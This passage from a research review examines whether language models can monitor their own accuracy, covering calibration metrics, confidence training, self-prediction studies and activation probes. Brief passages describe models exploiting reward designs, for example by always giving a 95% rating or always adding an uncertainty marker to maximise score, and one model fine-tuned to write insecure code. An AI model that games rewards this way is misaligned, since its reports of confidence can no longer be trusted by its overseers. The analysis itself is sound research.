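The questionnaire is one of three metacognition tasks, and metacognition is one of four equally weighted dimensions, so the questionnaire makes up a twelfth of the overall score. If the ratings convert linearly to a scale from 0 to 100, a model that answered 5 instead of 3 throughout would gain about 4 points overall. In the paper's main results, only 2.5 points separate the three leading models. Questionnaire scores also correlate negatively with scores on most of the benchmark's other tasks, which is another reason to doubt that the questionnaire measures the intended ability. A better test would pair each statement with behaviour, for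 example by comparing how strongly a model says it accepts its limitations with how often it attempts questions it gets wrong.

### Text about language models

Training text also contains papers, news stories and tables of scores about what language models can do. Suppose a model learns from this text that language models get long multiplication right only 20% of the time, and its own accuracy happens to be 20% too. If it gives 20% confidence for every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) on these problems is zero, but anyone who had read the same text could have given the same rating.

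To find out where the 20% comes from, an experimenter could raise the model's accuracy to 90% by training it on worked multiplications that mention neither confidence nor language models. If the model monitors its own calculations, its average confidence should rise to about 90%. If it relies on a learned description, its confidence should lag behind, and if it stays at 20%, the ECE will be 0.70. With $C$ for average confidence and $A$ for accuracy, a simple measure of how well confidence keeps up is

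$$\frac{C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}$$

This score is 1 if confidence rises as much as accuracy and 0 if confidence doesn't change. A model whose confidence rose from 20% to 34% would score 0.2.

A model's confidence could also rise because it has learned from thousands of worked examples that text in this format contains no hesitation. To test for this, the experimenter should train another copy on the same problems with wrong products. That copy's accuracy wouldn't improve, so its confidence shouldn't rise either if the model is monitoring itself.

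Average confidence is not enough to show that a model monitors itself, because training might replace "models are bad at this" with "I am good at this". The experimenter also needs to check whether, among problems of the same length, the model gives lower ratings to the products it gets wrong. A model that rates every product at 90% may have an up-to-date self-description, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its ratings don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

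### Post-training on what the assistant is

Developers often train assistants to say that they are AI systems, can make mistakes and lack a body. A model can then describe its limits correctly by repeating what it was trained to say. *AwarenessBench* has 1,456 questions of this kind, such as whether the model needs three meals a day to live. On average, the models covered 62% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, one of the two largest gains in the benchmark. The paper suggests that this reflects safety training, and notes that some providers reportedly instruct their models to acknowledge lacking humanlike experience.

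Post-training can make a model look as if it judges its own confidence well. If developers reward caution on medical questions and the model often gets those questions wrong, its caution will predict its errors. To test for this, an experimenter could train one copy of a model to describe itself as good at chemistry and another to describe itself as bad at it, without changing their knowledge of chemistry. If the copies then give different confidence ratings to individual chemistry answers, the ratings depend on the self-description.

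### Perez and Long's proposal

*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (Perez and Long, 2023) proposes a way to make self-reports informative despite these influences. Perez and Long want to know whether AI systems have experiences or desires, and they regard current models' statements on the subject as spurious. Nobody can check a model's answer to "Do you feel pain?", so they would train the model on questions about itself that have known answers, such as whether it can solve a certain problem, what tools it can use, and which part of a prompt most influenced its reply. They would leave some categories of these questions out of the training. If the model answered those correctly too, it might have learned to consult its internal states, and might do the same when asked about pain.

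The argument works only if the model has no easier way than introspection to get the answers right. Perez and Long would remove training text about the model and about similar models. They would also limit the model's chances to produce many answers and work out its abilities by inspecting them. They would then train a control model on matched questions that require no introspection. For example, the main model would learn to answer "What is your average accuracy on SAT math questions?", while the control model would learn the average accuracy on those questions in general. If the main model then reports a state with a probability of 60% and the control model with a probability of 20%, the ratio of 3 is evidence that the main model has that state.

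That ratio shows that training on self-directed questions changed the answer, but not why. The model could have learned from those questions that it resembles a person in many ways, and inferred that it also resembles one in feeling pain. A model could also guess the answers in categories kept out of training, because facts about AI systems are correlated. For example, a model that has learned it is a large, recent system could guess its tools and its accuracy. A question about something that differs between two otherwise identical copies would be more informative.

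Perez and Long are not confident that the method will work, and they point out that a model with no training text about consciousness may be unable to discuss it coherently. They also suggest asking opposite leading questions, such as "You're conscious, right?" and "You aren't conscious, right?", since a model that agrees with both is not giving a useful report. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues likewise require that a model answer from knowledge of its internal states, not because its training data imply the answer.

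### Teaching a behaviour without describing it

An experimenter can keep a fact about a model out of its training text by creating the fact afterwards. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues did this by fine-tuning models (training them further on a limited set of examples) to have tendencies such as seeking or avoiding risk. The examples showed the behaviour but did not name it. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models then described their new tendencies with significant accuracy, although nothing in the prompts pointed to them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that another model, fine-tuned on insecure code, could state "The code I write is insecure".

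These models cannot have copied the descriptions from earlier text about themselves. The results also show that a model's self-description can change along with its behaviour, even when it isn't trained to describe itself. A rise in average confidence in the multiplication test might come from the same kind of change.

Follow-up work suggests that the change inside the model can be very simple. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. An adapter of this kind leaves a weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two trained vectors, so that an input $x$ gives

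$$Wx+b\,(a^{\top}x)$$

Here $a^{\top}x$ is a single number, so the adapter can only add a multiple of the same vector $b$. The paper also recovered the full behavioural effect with one steering vector, and found that these representations were domain-specific. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Wang et al. (2025) sometimes obtained the self-reports after training only a bias vector, which adds the same amount whatever the input.

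If the vector $b$ makes anything related to risk more likely in the output, the model will choose more gambles and be more likely to call itself bold. Its self-report is accurate and has the same cause as its behaviour, but no process in the model has monitored that behaviour. The report might still count as introspective under Comșa and Shanahan's definition, since an internal state helped cause it.

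One control would be to ask the model about other people. If it also describes its user and the average person as bold, the vector has made the model more likely to call anyone bold. That would explain a domain-specific vector better than a general ability to inspect one's own tendencies would.

### Randomly assigned decision weights

Plunkett and colleagues tested self-reports about something more precise than a broad tendency. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of a particular kind. Macbeth, for instance, was shopping for a condo, and the condos differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute, the researchers drew a weight $\omega_i$ at random between −100 and 100. The character chose whichever option had the higher total

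$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's normalized value on attribute $i$. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and common sense about condos was no help in guessing his weights.

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character, without showing them the assigned weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimated weights correlated with the assigned weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table shows how well these reports correlated with the estimated weights.

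| Reports tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned preferences, model without fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Assigned preferences, after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Assigned preferences, after further training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The results from the models without fine-tuning show that general knowledge barely helped in reporting the weights. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.54 means that its reports accounted for about 29% of the variance in its weights. For the further training, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models the correct weights of 50 characters and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the groups. The improvement therefore did not come from memorizing reports about the tested characters. By comparison, the highest correlation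 researchers have found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

The last two rows cover new characters, for whom the models relied on their own ideas of what someone like Jean Valjean would want in a breakfast cereal. The training carried over to these characters, which is encouraging, but their preferences are not random, so an outsider could guess many of the weights. The training may have taught the models to make or express such guesses better.

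Even the accurate reports about random weights could come from stored knowledge. Each training example paired an instruction to imagine being Macbeth with the choice he made. A model could treat fifty such examples as facts about Macbeth and learn from them that he dislikes high ceilings, as a reader might. When asked for his weights, it could retrieve that description without examining the process that makes its choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have made the model tend to report the weights accurately without introspecting.

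The assigned weights differ from the weights in use, which allows a partial test of self-monitoring. If GPT-4o's reports follow the weights in use, and match the assigned weights only for that reason, they should correlate with the assigned weights at about $0.54\times0.84=0.45$. If they follow the assigned weights directly, the correlation should be about $0.54/0.84=0.64$. The lower figure would be evidence for self-monitoring but not proof, because a stored description and the model's choices could both inherit the same errors from the 50 examples.

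### Training on records of right and wrong answers

Researchers can also train a model's confidence directly by recording which answers it gets right and using the results as labels. The model may then learn which kinds of question it tends to fail, and get good calibration and a good AUROC on new questions from the same source. A table of the model's accuracy by topic would do equally well on those questions. To detect this reliance on question type, an experimenter has to test the model where question type no longer predicts success.

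Cacioli pre-registered an experiment of this type on Gemma 3 4B, the small model that rated nearly every answer close to the maximum. He had it answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times and converted the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training the model on wrong answers, he planned to keep only the questions on which the model's most frequent answer was right, which left 1,107.

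On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC of the model's ratings fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and the model's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The decision rule Cacioli had fixed in advance called for stopping at this point. The filter had removed almost every question with a low target, so the model could do well in training by always giving a rating of 95%.

Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, a change he had not pre-registered. The AUROC rose to 0.774. It was 0.501 when he shuffled the targets among the questions, so learning the format did not explain the improvement. However, almost all the ratings were either 5% or 95%. Of the answers rated 5%, 22.3% were right, and of those rated 95%, 77.1% were right, which gives an ECE of about 0.18. Accuracy was still 7.5 percentage points below its starting level.

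Shuffling the targets breaks their connection to both self-monitoring and surface cues, so it cannot show which one the model uses. Cacioli also looked within groups of questions on which the model had similar success rates and found no reliable improvement. A model that had only learned which questions are easy and which are hard would give that result, but correctness also varies less within such groups, which makes any improvement harder to detect.

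Cacioli tested transfer on MMLU, which the training did not include. The AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616, while accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, far more than expected from training on 2,000 trivia questions. The training had also changed how the model wrote its answers, so he had to extract them with a different program. The shuffled control produced readable answers to only 66 of the 498 questions, which makes it a poor comparison. Cacioli says the result needs replication.

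#### Rewarding accurate ratings

Other researchers use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers with ratings and receives a reward for each. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with the reward

$$R=z-(c-z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is $2cq-c^2$, which is highest at $c=q$. The reward therefore favours accurate ratings. Training lowered the model's ECE, but its AUROC did not improve.

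Wang and colleagues trace this to the ratings that models give before training. In Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, fewer than 5% of the ratings were below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can only reward ratings that the model produces. If the model gives rating $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the gradient on that rating's raw score is

$$\pi_i(u_i-J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for the rating and $J$ is the average reward. A rating that the model gives 1% of the time therefore has little influence on training, however good it would be. The model mostly shifted probability among its usual high ratings, which can improve calibration on average without separating right answers from wrong ones.

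After this training, accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower, about a quarter of the drop in accuracy. This is the same kind of lag as in the multiplication test, although the comparison here is between two sets of problems rather than one set before and after training.

To fix the problem, Wang and colleagues first fine-tune the model on a wide range of ratings. They sample 50 responses to a question and set the target for each response to the average of the question's success rate and that response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, each right response gets a target of 0.7 and each wrong one 0.2. They report better calibration and a higher AUROC with five reinforcement-learning methods across 16 benchmarks. A model can estimate the success rate from the question alone,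 but it can learn to predict correctness within a question only by using something about the particular response.

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had more success with the same reward, written in a different form. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. A model that rated every answer at 35.8% would score 0.230, so the trained model must have rated its right answers higher, on average, than its wrong ones. Part of that gap could come from differences in difficulty between the question sets.

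Guo and colleagues trained a model to write a marker in its reasoning when it was uncertain. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. Under these rewards, writing the marker raises the expected score when the chance of being right is below about 57%. Across six question sets, the share of wrong answers accompanied by a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. But the trained model was right only 28.5% of the time, so even a model that couldn't tell which of its answers were likely to be wrong would have scored highest on average by writing the marker every time. The rise is therefore weak evidence of self-assessment unless the marker is much rarer on right answers.

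#### Transfer to invented facts

Park and colleagues made a more direct attempt to exclude surface cues. They trained models on their two-conversation test, giving one point for a right answer and another if the model's yes or no about whether it knew the answer matched the outcome. Without the point for a right answer, a model could have earned full marks by answering every question wrong and saying it knew none of the answers. Ordinary training methods could not easily link the two conversations, so the researchers made copies of each model with random changes to its weights, scored the copies, and moved the original's weights towards those of the copies that did better.

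In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the type 2 d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93, about the same as GPT 5.2's 0.94. Accuracy fell slightly, from 42.9% to 41.9%, so better answers don't explain the improvement. Fleming and Lau advise against this version of d′, but the area under the type 2 ROC curve improved as well.

For the transfer test, Park and colleagues first taught a model invented facts and then trained its self-knowledge only on TriviaQA. Its judgements about the invented facts also improved, although it had never received a confidence label for any of them. The researchers also report improvements on other question sets and in languages other than English. However, the model could be relying on familiarity, saying yes whenever it has seen the names in a question before. Such answers would reflect something about its training, but not whether it had learned the particular answer.

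### Can a trained signal count as monitoring?

Guo and colleagues argue that confidence training sharpens a signal that the model already has. Before training, the model gave mostly high ratings to right and wrong answers alike. Afterwards, it gave many wrong answers low ratings, while its internal representations changed little. Cacioli's results also suggest a pre-existing signal, since a probe could separate Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones before he trained its ratings. On this view, the ratings still measure the model's own signal even though it learned to give them from an answer key, just as a thermometer calibrated against known temperatures still measures temperature.

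The comparison with a thermometer assumes that a model's confidence ratings depend on its uncertainty, which the critics dispute. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, but training on confidence labels rewards a model for using anything that predicts correctness. Small changes to the model's internal representations during training don't show which information the ratings use, because the model may already represent both a topic's difficulty and its own uncertainty about an answer. A predictor trained on many models' records could learn the same regularities without access to those models' internal states. Cacioli also says that success in his experiment would not show a change in the model's underlying metacognitive capacity.

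How a model learned to rate its answers therefore matters less than what the ratings depend on after training. Experimenters can test this by sampling several answers to the same question and comparing the ratings of the right and wrong ones. The question's topic, length and fame are the same for every answer, so a model that has learned to use only such cues will have an AUROC of 0.5. A higher score would show that the ratings depend on something about the particular answer, although the model might be checking that answer as it would check anyone else's.

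Another test starts with two identical copies of a model that has finished its confidence training. The experimenter teaches both copies about the same invented people, mentioning each name equally often, but tells only one copy where they were born. If confidence depends on what a model knows, only that copy should become more confident about the birthplaces. The multiplication experiment would test the same thing for a skill, as long as the experimenter added no new confidence labels.

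Finally, the training should carry over to decisions that it did not reward, such as bets on the model's own answers. If training improves a model's ratings but not its bets, it has probably changed only how the model reports its confidence. Learned phrasing and surface cues become much less plausible explanations if the bets also improve, including among answers to the same question.

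## Does a model predict its own accuracy better than another model can?

Researchers compare how well a language model predicts its own mistakes with how well another model predicts them. If the other model does equally well, the first model's predictions need not depend on information that only it has. Similarly, a teacher who has marked a student's homework all year may predict the student's exam mistakes as well as the student can.

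Equal scores don't show that a model lacks self-monitoring, because it could reach the same predictions by a different route. A higher score for the model predicting itself doesn't show self-monitoring either, since that model may be better at predicting every model. To allow for this, researchers can have both models predict both targets. If $A_{ij}$ is the score of predictor $i$ on target $j$, the average advantage of predicting oneself is

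$$\tfrac12\big[(A_{11}-A_{21})+(A_{22}-A_{12})\big]$$

Suppose model 1 scores 0.80 at predicting its own accuracy and 0.85 at predicting model 2's, while model 2 scores 0.75 at predicting model 1's accuracy and 0.80 at predicting its own. Model 1 outscores model 2 by 0.05 at predicting either model, so the self-advantage is zero.

### How much may the outsider compute?

The result also depends on what the outsider is allowed to see and how much computation it can use. An outsider with a copy of the model's weights could run the copy and see what it answers, so the model would have no advantage. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, therefore count a process as introspection only if it gives a system information about its internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available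 to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. The process can still make mistakes, as long as the third party's methods make more within that limit.

Applying this criterion still requires deciding what the third party can see. For the imaginary machine that compares its token probability with a threshold, the result depends on whether the third party can read that probability. The third party must also not be allowed to ask the model for its self-report and repeat it, or no self-report could be more accurate than the third party's prediction.

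Song and colleagues proposed the criterion in reply to Comșa and Shanahan, who had argued that a model can introspect on its own sampling temperature. A higher temperature makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often. Whoever runs the model sets the temperature, so the model can't have learned the current value in training. Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini models to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether their temperature was high or low. The temperature affects the judgement through the sentence, so a correct judgement satisfies their causal definition of introspection, and they call it a minimal example.

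Song and colleagues object with an analogy. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now say correctly whether they have a fever, and their body temperature helped cause the report, but anyone else could have read the same thermometer. Similarly, anyone could read the sentence about elephants and guess the model's sampling temperature.

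They also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one study, the models were asked to write a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or a sentence with neither instruction, at temperatures from 0 to 2. They nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In the other study, the models judged the temperature used for their own sentences and for those of other models. They did no better than chance, and a model judged its own sentences no more accurately than a different model did.

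These results cast doubt on the temperature example, but they don't settle which definition is better, because Comșa and Shanahan's definition requires only that some reports have the right causal history. The comparison between models is also weak evidence about privileged access, since no predictor can show an advantage when all of them perform at chance. Temperature is also a poor target for introspection, because the sampling procedure applies it after the network has computed its scores, so the network can detect it only from the tokens already chosen. A model could still have an advantage if it compared those tokens with the ones it would have ranked highest, but nothing in the results suggests that these models did so.

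### Predicting the second character of an answer

The comparison is fairer if the outsider can study the target's past behaviour. Binder and colleagues let it do this in *Looking Inward*, which gave the best-known early evidence of a self-advantage. They asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts, without letting them write out any reasoning. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its own continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They also asked whether the model would have given an even number or chosen the option that makes more money.

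Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour. On six sets of tasks not used in training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama predicting GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, by about 15 percentage points on average, so the advantage can't come from one model being the better predictor in general. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. In GPT-3.5, the advantage was only 0.8 points.

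Binder and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This second round of training included no questions about GPT-4o's own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If GPT-4o had been relying on a fixed description of itself from the first round of training, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

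They suggest that the models simulate themselves, with the network first computing the answer it would give and later layers extracting a property of that answer. This would explain why the models failed to predict the length of a long response or the sentiment of a film review they would write, since the network can't compute a whole review before producing a single token. This explanation also weakens the result as evidence of metacognition, because a model that computes "Fuji" and picks out the second letter is doing the original task with one more step and doesn't need to represent the answer as its own.

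Self-simulation is also less useful for predicting mistakes. It can tell a model that it would answer "Chicago", and so what the second letter would be, but not whether David Soul actually comes from Chicago. A model that has an advantage in predicting its own outputs may therefore have none in predicting its own accuracy. The advantage didn't hold for every kind of output either. Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior slightly better, at 76.5%. Kadavath and colleagues ran the one earlier comparison on accuracy, using P(IK) with models of about GPT-3's ability. *Looking Inward* describes the results as mixed but generally positive.

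### Models that differ only in their random seed

A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, and this alone can produce a self-advantage. Suppose a model ignores the question about its own behaviour and just guesses a typical continuation. The same training shaped the guess and the model's behaviour, so the guess will match that behaviour better than it matches the behaviour of a model with different training. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore compared each model with others of varying similarity, including some that differed only in the random seed used in training.

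They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning. The test items were pairs of sentences, $S_1$ and $S_2$, that differed in a small way that made one of them ungrammatical. The model's direct preference is the difference in log probability,

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}}=\log P(S_1)-\log P(S_2)$$

They obtained a second preference, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, by asking the model questions such as which of two sentences is better English, then comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies. If a model's answers draw on its own sentence probabilities, its $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ should correlate more closely with its own $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ than with that of a nearly identical model.

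On the 294 pairs on which the models differed enough to be informative, a model's replies predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. The correlation between replies and probabilities tended to be higher for more similar models, with no further increase when a model was paired with itself, and it never exceeded 0.25. The results were the same when the models chose between two words to continue a text, even if the text was a random sequence of words, where there is no correct choice that could make different models agree.

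The finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Song and colleagues have good evidence that these models don't answer questions about grammar by reading off their own sentence probabilities. But "Which is the better English sentence?" is about English, so it doesn't require a model to report its own probabilities, even if it could. They didn't test models on predicting themselves, with or without practice. The near-twins were all OLMo 2 models of 7 or 13 billion parameters without post-training, which are hardly the models most likely to introspect. A near-twin is still a much better control than GPT-4o was for Llama, and *Looking Inward* had no comparable control.

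### Llama and Qwen predict each other's mistakes

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether models predict their own accuracy better than other models can. They collected free-form answers to MMLU questions from several models and had a judge model with access to the correct answers grade them. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Each predictor trained on close to 10,000 graded questions and was tested on about 3,500 new ones. The prompt named the target model and asked for "yes" or "no", and the probability of "yes" served as the prediction.

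In one condition, where the predictor had only the question, Llama predicted its own results with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always said "yes" would have done just as well. The AUROC of such a predictor would be 0.5, the same as chance.

| Predictor | Target | Accuracy, question only | AUROC, question only | Accuracy, with answer | AUROC, with answer |
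|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Qwen2.5 72B | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

When the predictor could also read the target's answer, Qwen was the better predictor of both models' accuracy. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets more MMLU questions right and can therefore recognise more wrong answers. By the formula above, the self-advantage in AUROC was about −0.02. When a model checks its own answer, the false association that produced a mistake may also make the mistake look right. A second model often has different false associations.

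Xiao and colleagues included the question-only condition to remove this effect of knowledge. In that condition, the self-advantage was about 0.01, and it was 0.009 for Llama 3.1 8B paired with Qwen2.5 7B and 0.005 for Qwen2.5 7B paired with Qwen3 8B. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but all three are positive, so the results fit a very small self-advantage about as well as they fit none.

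Fine-tuning might overwrite whatever access a model has to itself, so Xiao and colleagues also had five smaller models predict their own and each other's accuracy without training. The average AUROC was 0.685 when a model predicted itself and 0.694 when it predicted another. Qwen3 8B was the best predictor for each of the five models, including those from other families.

### A predictor trained on eight models' records

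If a model can't predict its own mistakes better than another model can, there is little reason to train a separate predictor for each model. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a single Qwen3 8B predictor on graded answers from eight models, ranging from Qwen2.5 3B to Qwen2.5 72B. On average, its accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher than that of predictors trained on only one model's graded answers, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher.

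The pooled predictor also predicted the targets' mistakes better than the targets themselves did. Its AUROC for Qwen3 8B was 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy of Qwen3 8B trained only on its own record. For Llama 3 70B, its AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own P(True). For Phi-3-mini, whose record it was not trained on, its AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers.

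To find the source of this success, Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the input. Adding the letter of the target's chosen answer to the question raised the pooled predictor's accuracy by about 7 points, which suggests that it was checking answers against its own knowledge. Adding the full response helped further, because "I believe the answer is 4" gives more evidence about the chance of a mistake than "4" does. Removing the target's name hardly affected ranking, lowering the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847 in the version with only the answer letter. The predictor had mostly learned to judge whether an answer is right, regardless of which model gave it.

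Some of these comparisons give the pooled predictor an advantage. Xiao and colleagues trained it on as many examples as all eight single-target predictors combined, about eight times as many as any one of them. Llama's P(True) came from a model with no training in this task. The pooled predictor was also poorly calibrated on new material. When it was transferred from MMLU to TriviaQA, its AUROC matched that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its expected calibration error was 0.105. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the error to 0.031.

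If the goal is only to know which answers to trust, these results favour an outside predictor over the model's own confidence. They are weaker evidence on whether the model has private information, because an outside predictor can predict equally well without that information.

### When models make the same mistakes

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons could have missed privileged access because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. Suppose two models are both right on 60% of questions and both wrong on 20%, and each is the only one right on 10%. Each model is then right 70% of the time, and using the first model's record to predict the second's gives 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.76. This is as good as the question-only predictions of Llama and Qwen, and it requires no access to the second model.

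An outside model could therefore predict the target's accuracy well by using private information about its own likely success. If each model had equally good private information about itself, the outsider's would substitute for the target's, and the two models could tie.

Ashuach and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which had the same result on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. They recorded each model's activations at the last token before it answered each question, then trained linear probes to predict whether a target model would answer correctly. A self-probe used the target's own activations, and an external probe used another model's.

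Across all the questions, self-probes had no general advantage over external probes. Gemma's self-probe beat the external probes on factual questions, but Gemma's activations were also usually the best external source for predicting the other two models' accuracy, so they may just contain better information about how hard a question is.

The researchers then looked only at the questions where the target and the outside model had different results. They still trained the probes on all the questions. A probe trained only on disagreements could have learned to take any sign that the outside model would succeed as a sign that the target would fail. On these questions, the self-probe beat the best external probe in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. The advantage was about 5%, measured as the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closed:

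$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{self}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}{1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{external}}}$$

An improvement from 0.500 to 0.525, for example, counts as 5%. When Ashuach and colleagues added the larger Qwen3 32B, all four models still had a significant advantage on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, of 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. The advantage was less consistent on the third factual dataset, Mintaka.

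The advantage disappeared in mathematics. On the MATH problems, the self-probes were slightly behind the best external probe for all four models. They were also mostly behind on GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, though each pair of the smaller models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of those. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which is available to any model. Consistent with this, the advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and grew from about the tenth to fifteenth layer onwards, roughly where other research locates the recall of facts.

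The private signal is very weak, however. The reported differences and percentages imply that, averaged over layers, the self-probes' AUROCs were only about 0.49 to 0.57 on the TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions where the two models' results differed. On such questions, a linear probe on a model's own activations can barely predict which model will be right. Probes at the best layer did somewhat better, but their AUROC advantage was still at most 0.081.

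Selecting disagreements also puts the external probe at a disadvantage. In the example with two models, the first model's record predicts the second's with an AUROC of 0.76 on all questions but 0 on the disagreements, where it is always wrong. An external probe that relies on the outside model's private information will be misled in the same way, and could then perform worse than a self-probe that uses only the topic. So a gap on the disagreements shows that some model's activations contain information specific to that model's success, but that might be the outside model.

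Ashuach and colleagues argue that the disagreement questions aren't just harder, because the external probes got much worse on them while the self-probes kept an advantage. But the selection effect would produce the same pattern. A cleaner test would keep all the questions and train one probe on the outside model's activations and another on both models' activations. If adding the target's activations helps more than adding those of a third model, the target has information about itself that the others lack.

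### Information a model has and information it uses

The two studies of accuracy conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Xiao and colleagues find little or no self-knowledge, while Ashuach and colleagues find privileged self-knowledge on factual questions, but neither finds a clear advantage across a full set of questions. MMLU mixes recall with reasoning, and Xiao and colleagues did not analyse disagreements separately, so their averages could have hidden a small advantage on recall questions. The tiny positive values in the question-only condition are consistent with such an advantage.

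A linear probe shows that a model's activations contain information about whether its answer will be correct, but not that the model uses that information. Fine-tuning a model to predict its own accuracy gets the information into its output, but the training may have created that ability. Neither method shows that a model without this training uses information unavailable to other models when asked how sure it is.

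Steering could help test whether a model uses the information that gives the self-probe its advantage. Ashuach and colleagues propose changing the activations along the direction their probe found, to see whether the model's answers become more or less accurate. For metacognition, it would be more relevant to measure changes in the model's stated confidence or its willingness to abstain. If these changed on the questions where other models' results differ from its own, that would show the model uses this information.

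It is also unclear what the factual probes respond to. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, as in "This text discusses David Soul and city". On the three factual sets, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance, so much of the signal depends on which people and things a question mentions. The probes could be responding to how famous David Soul is, a surface cue that every model shares, or to how much this particular model has learned about him, which is the kind of private information a self-assessment should use. Teaching two copies of a model different facts about the same invented people would separate these possibilities.

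Both studies used open models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, with at most 72 billion parameters. Most of the probing used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Qwen3 32B had about the same advantage on factual tasks as these smaller models, so the advantage did not appear to grow with size, but one larger model is too few to establish a trend.

### Do a model's own explanations predict its behaviour better?

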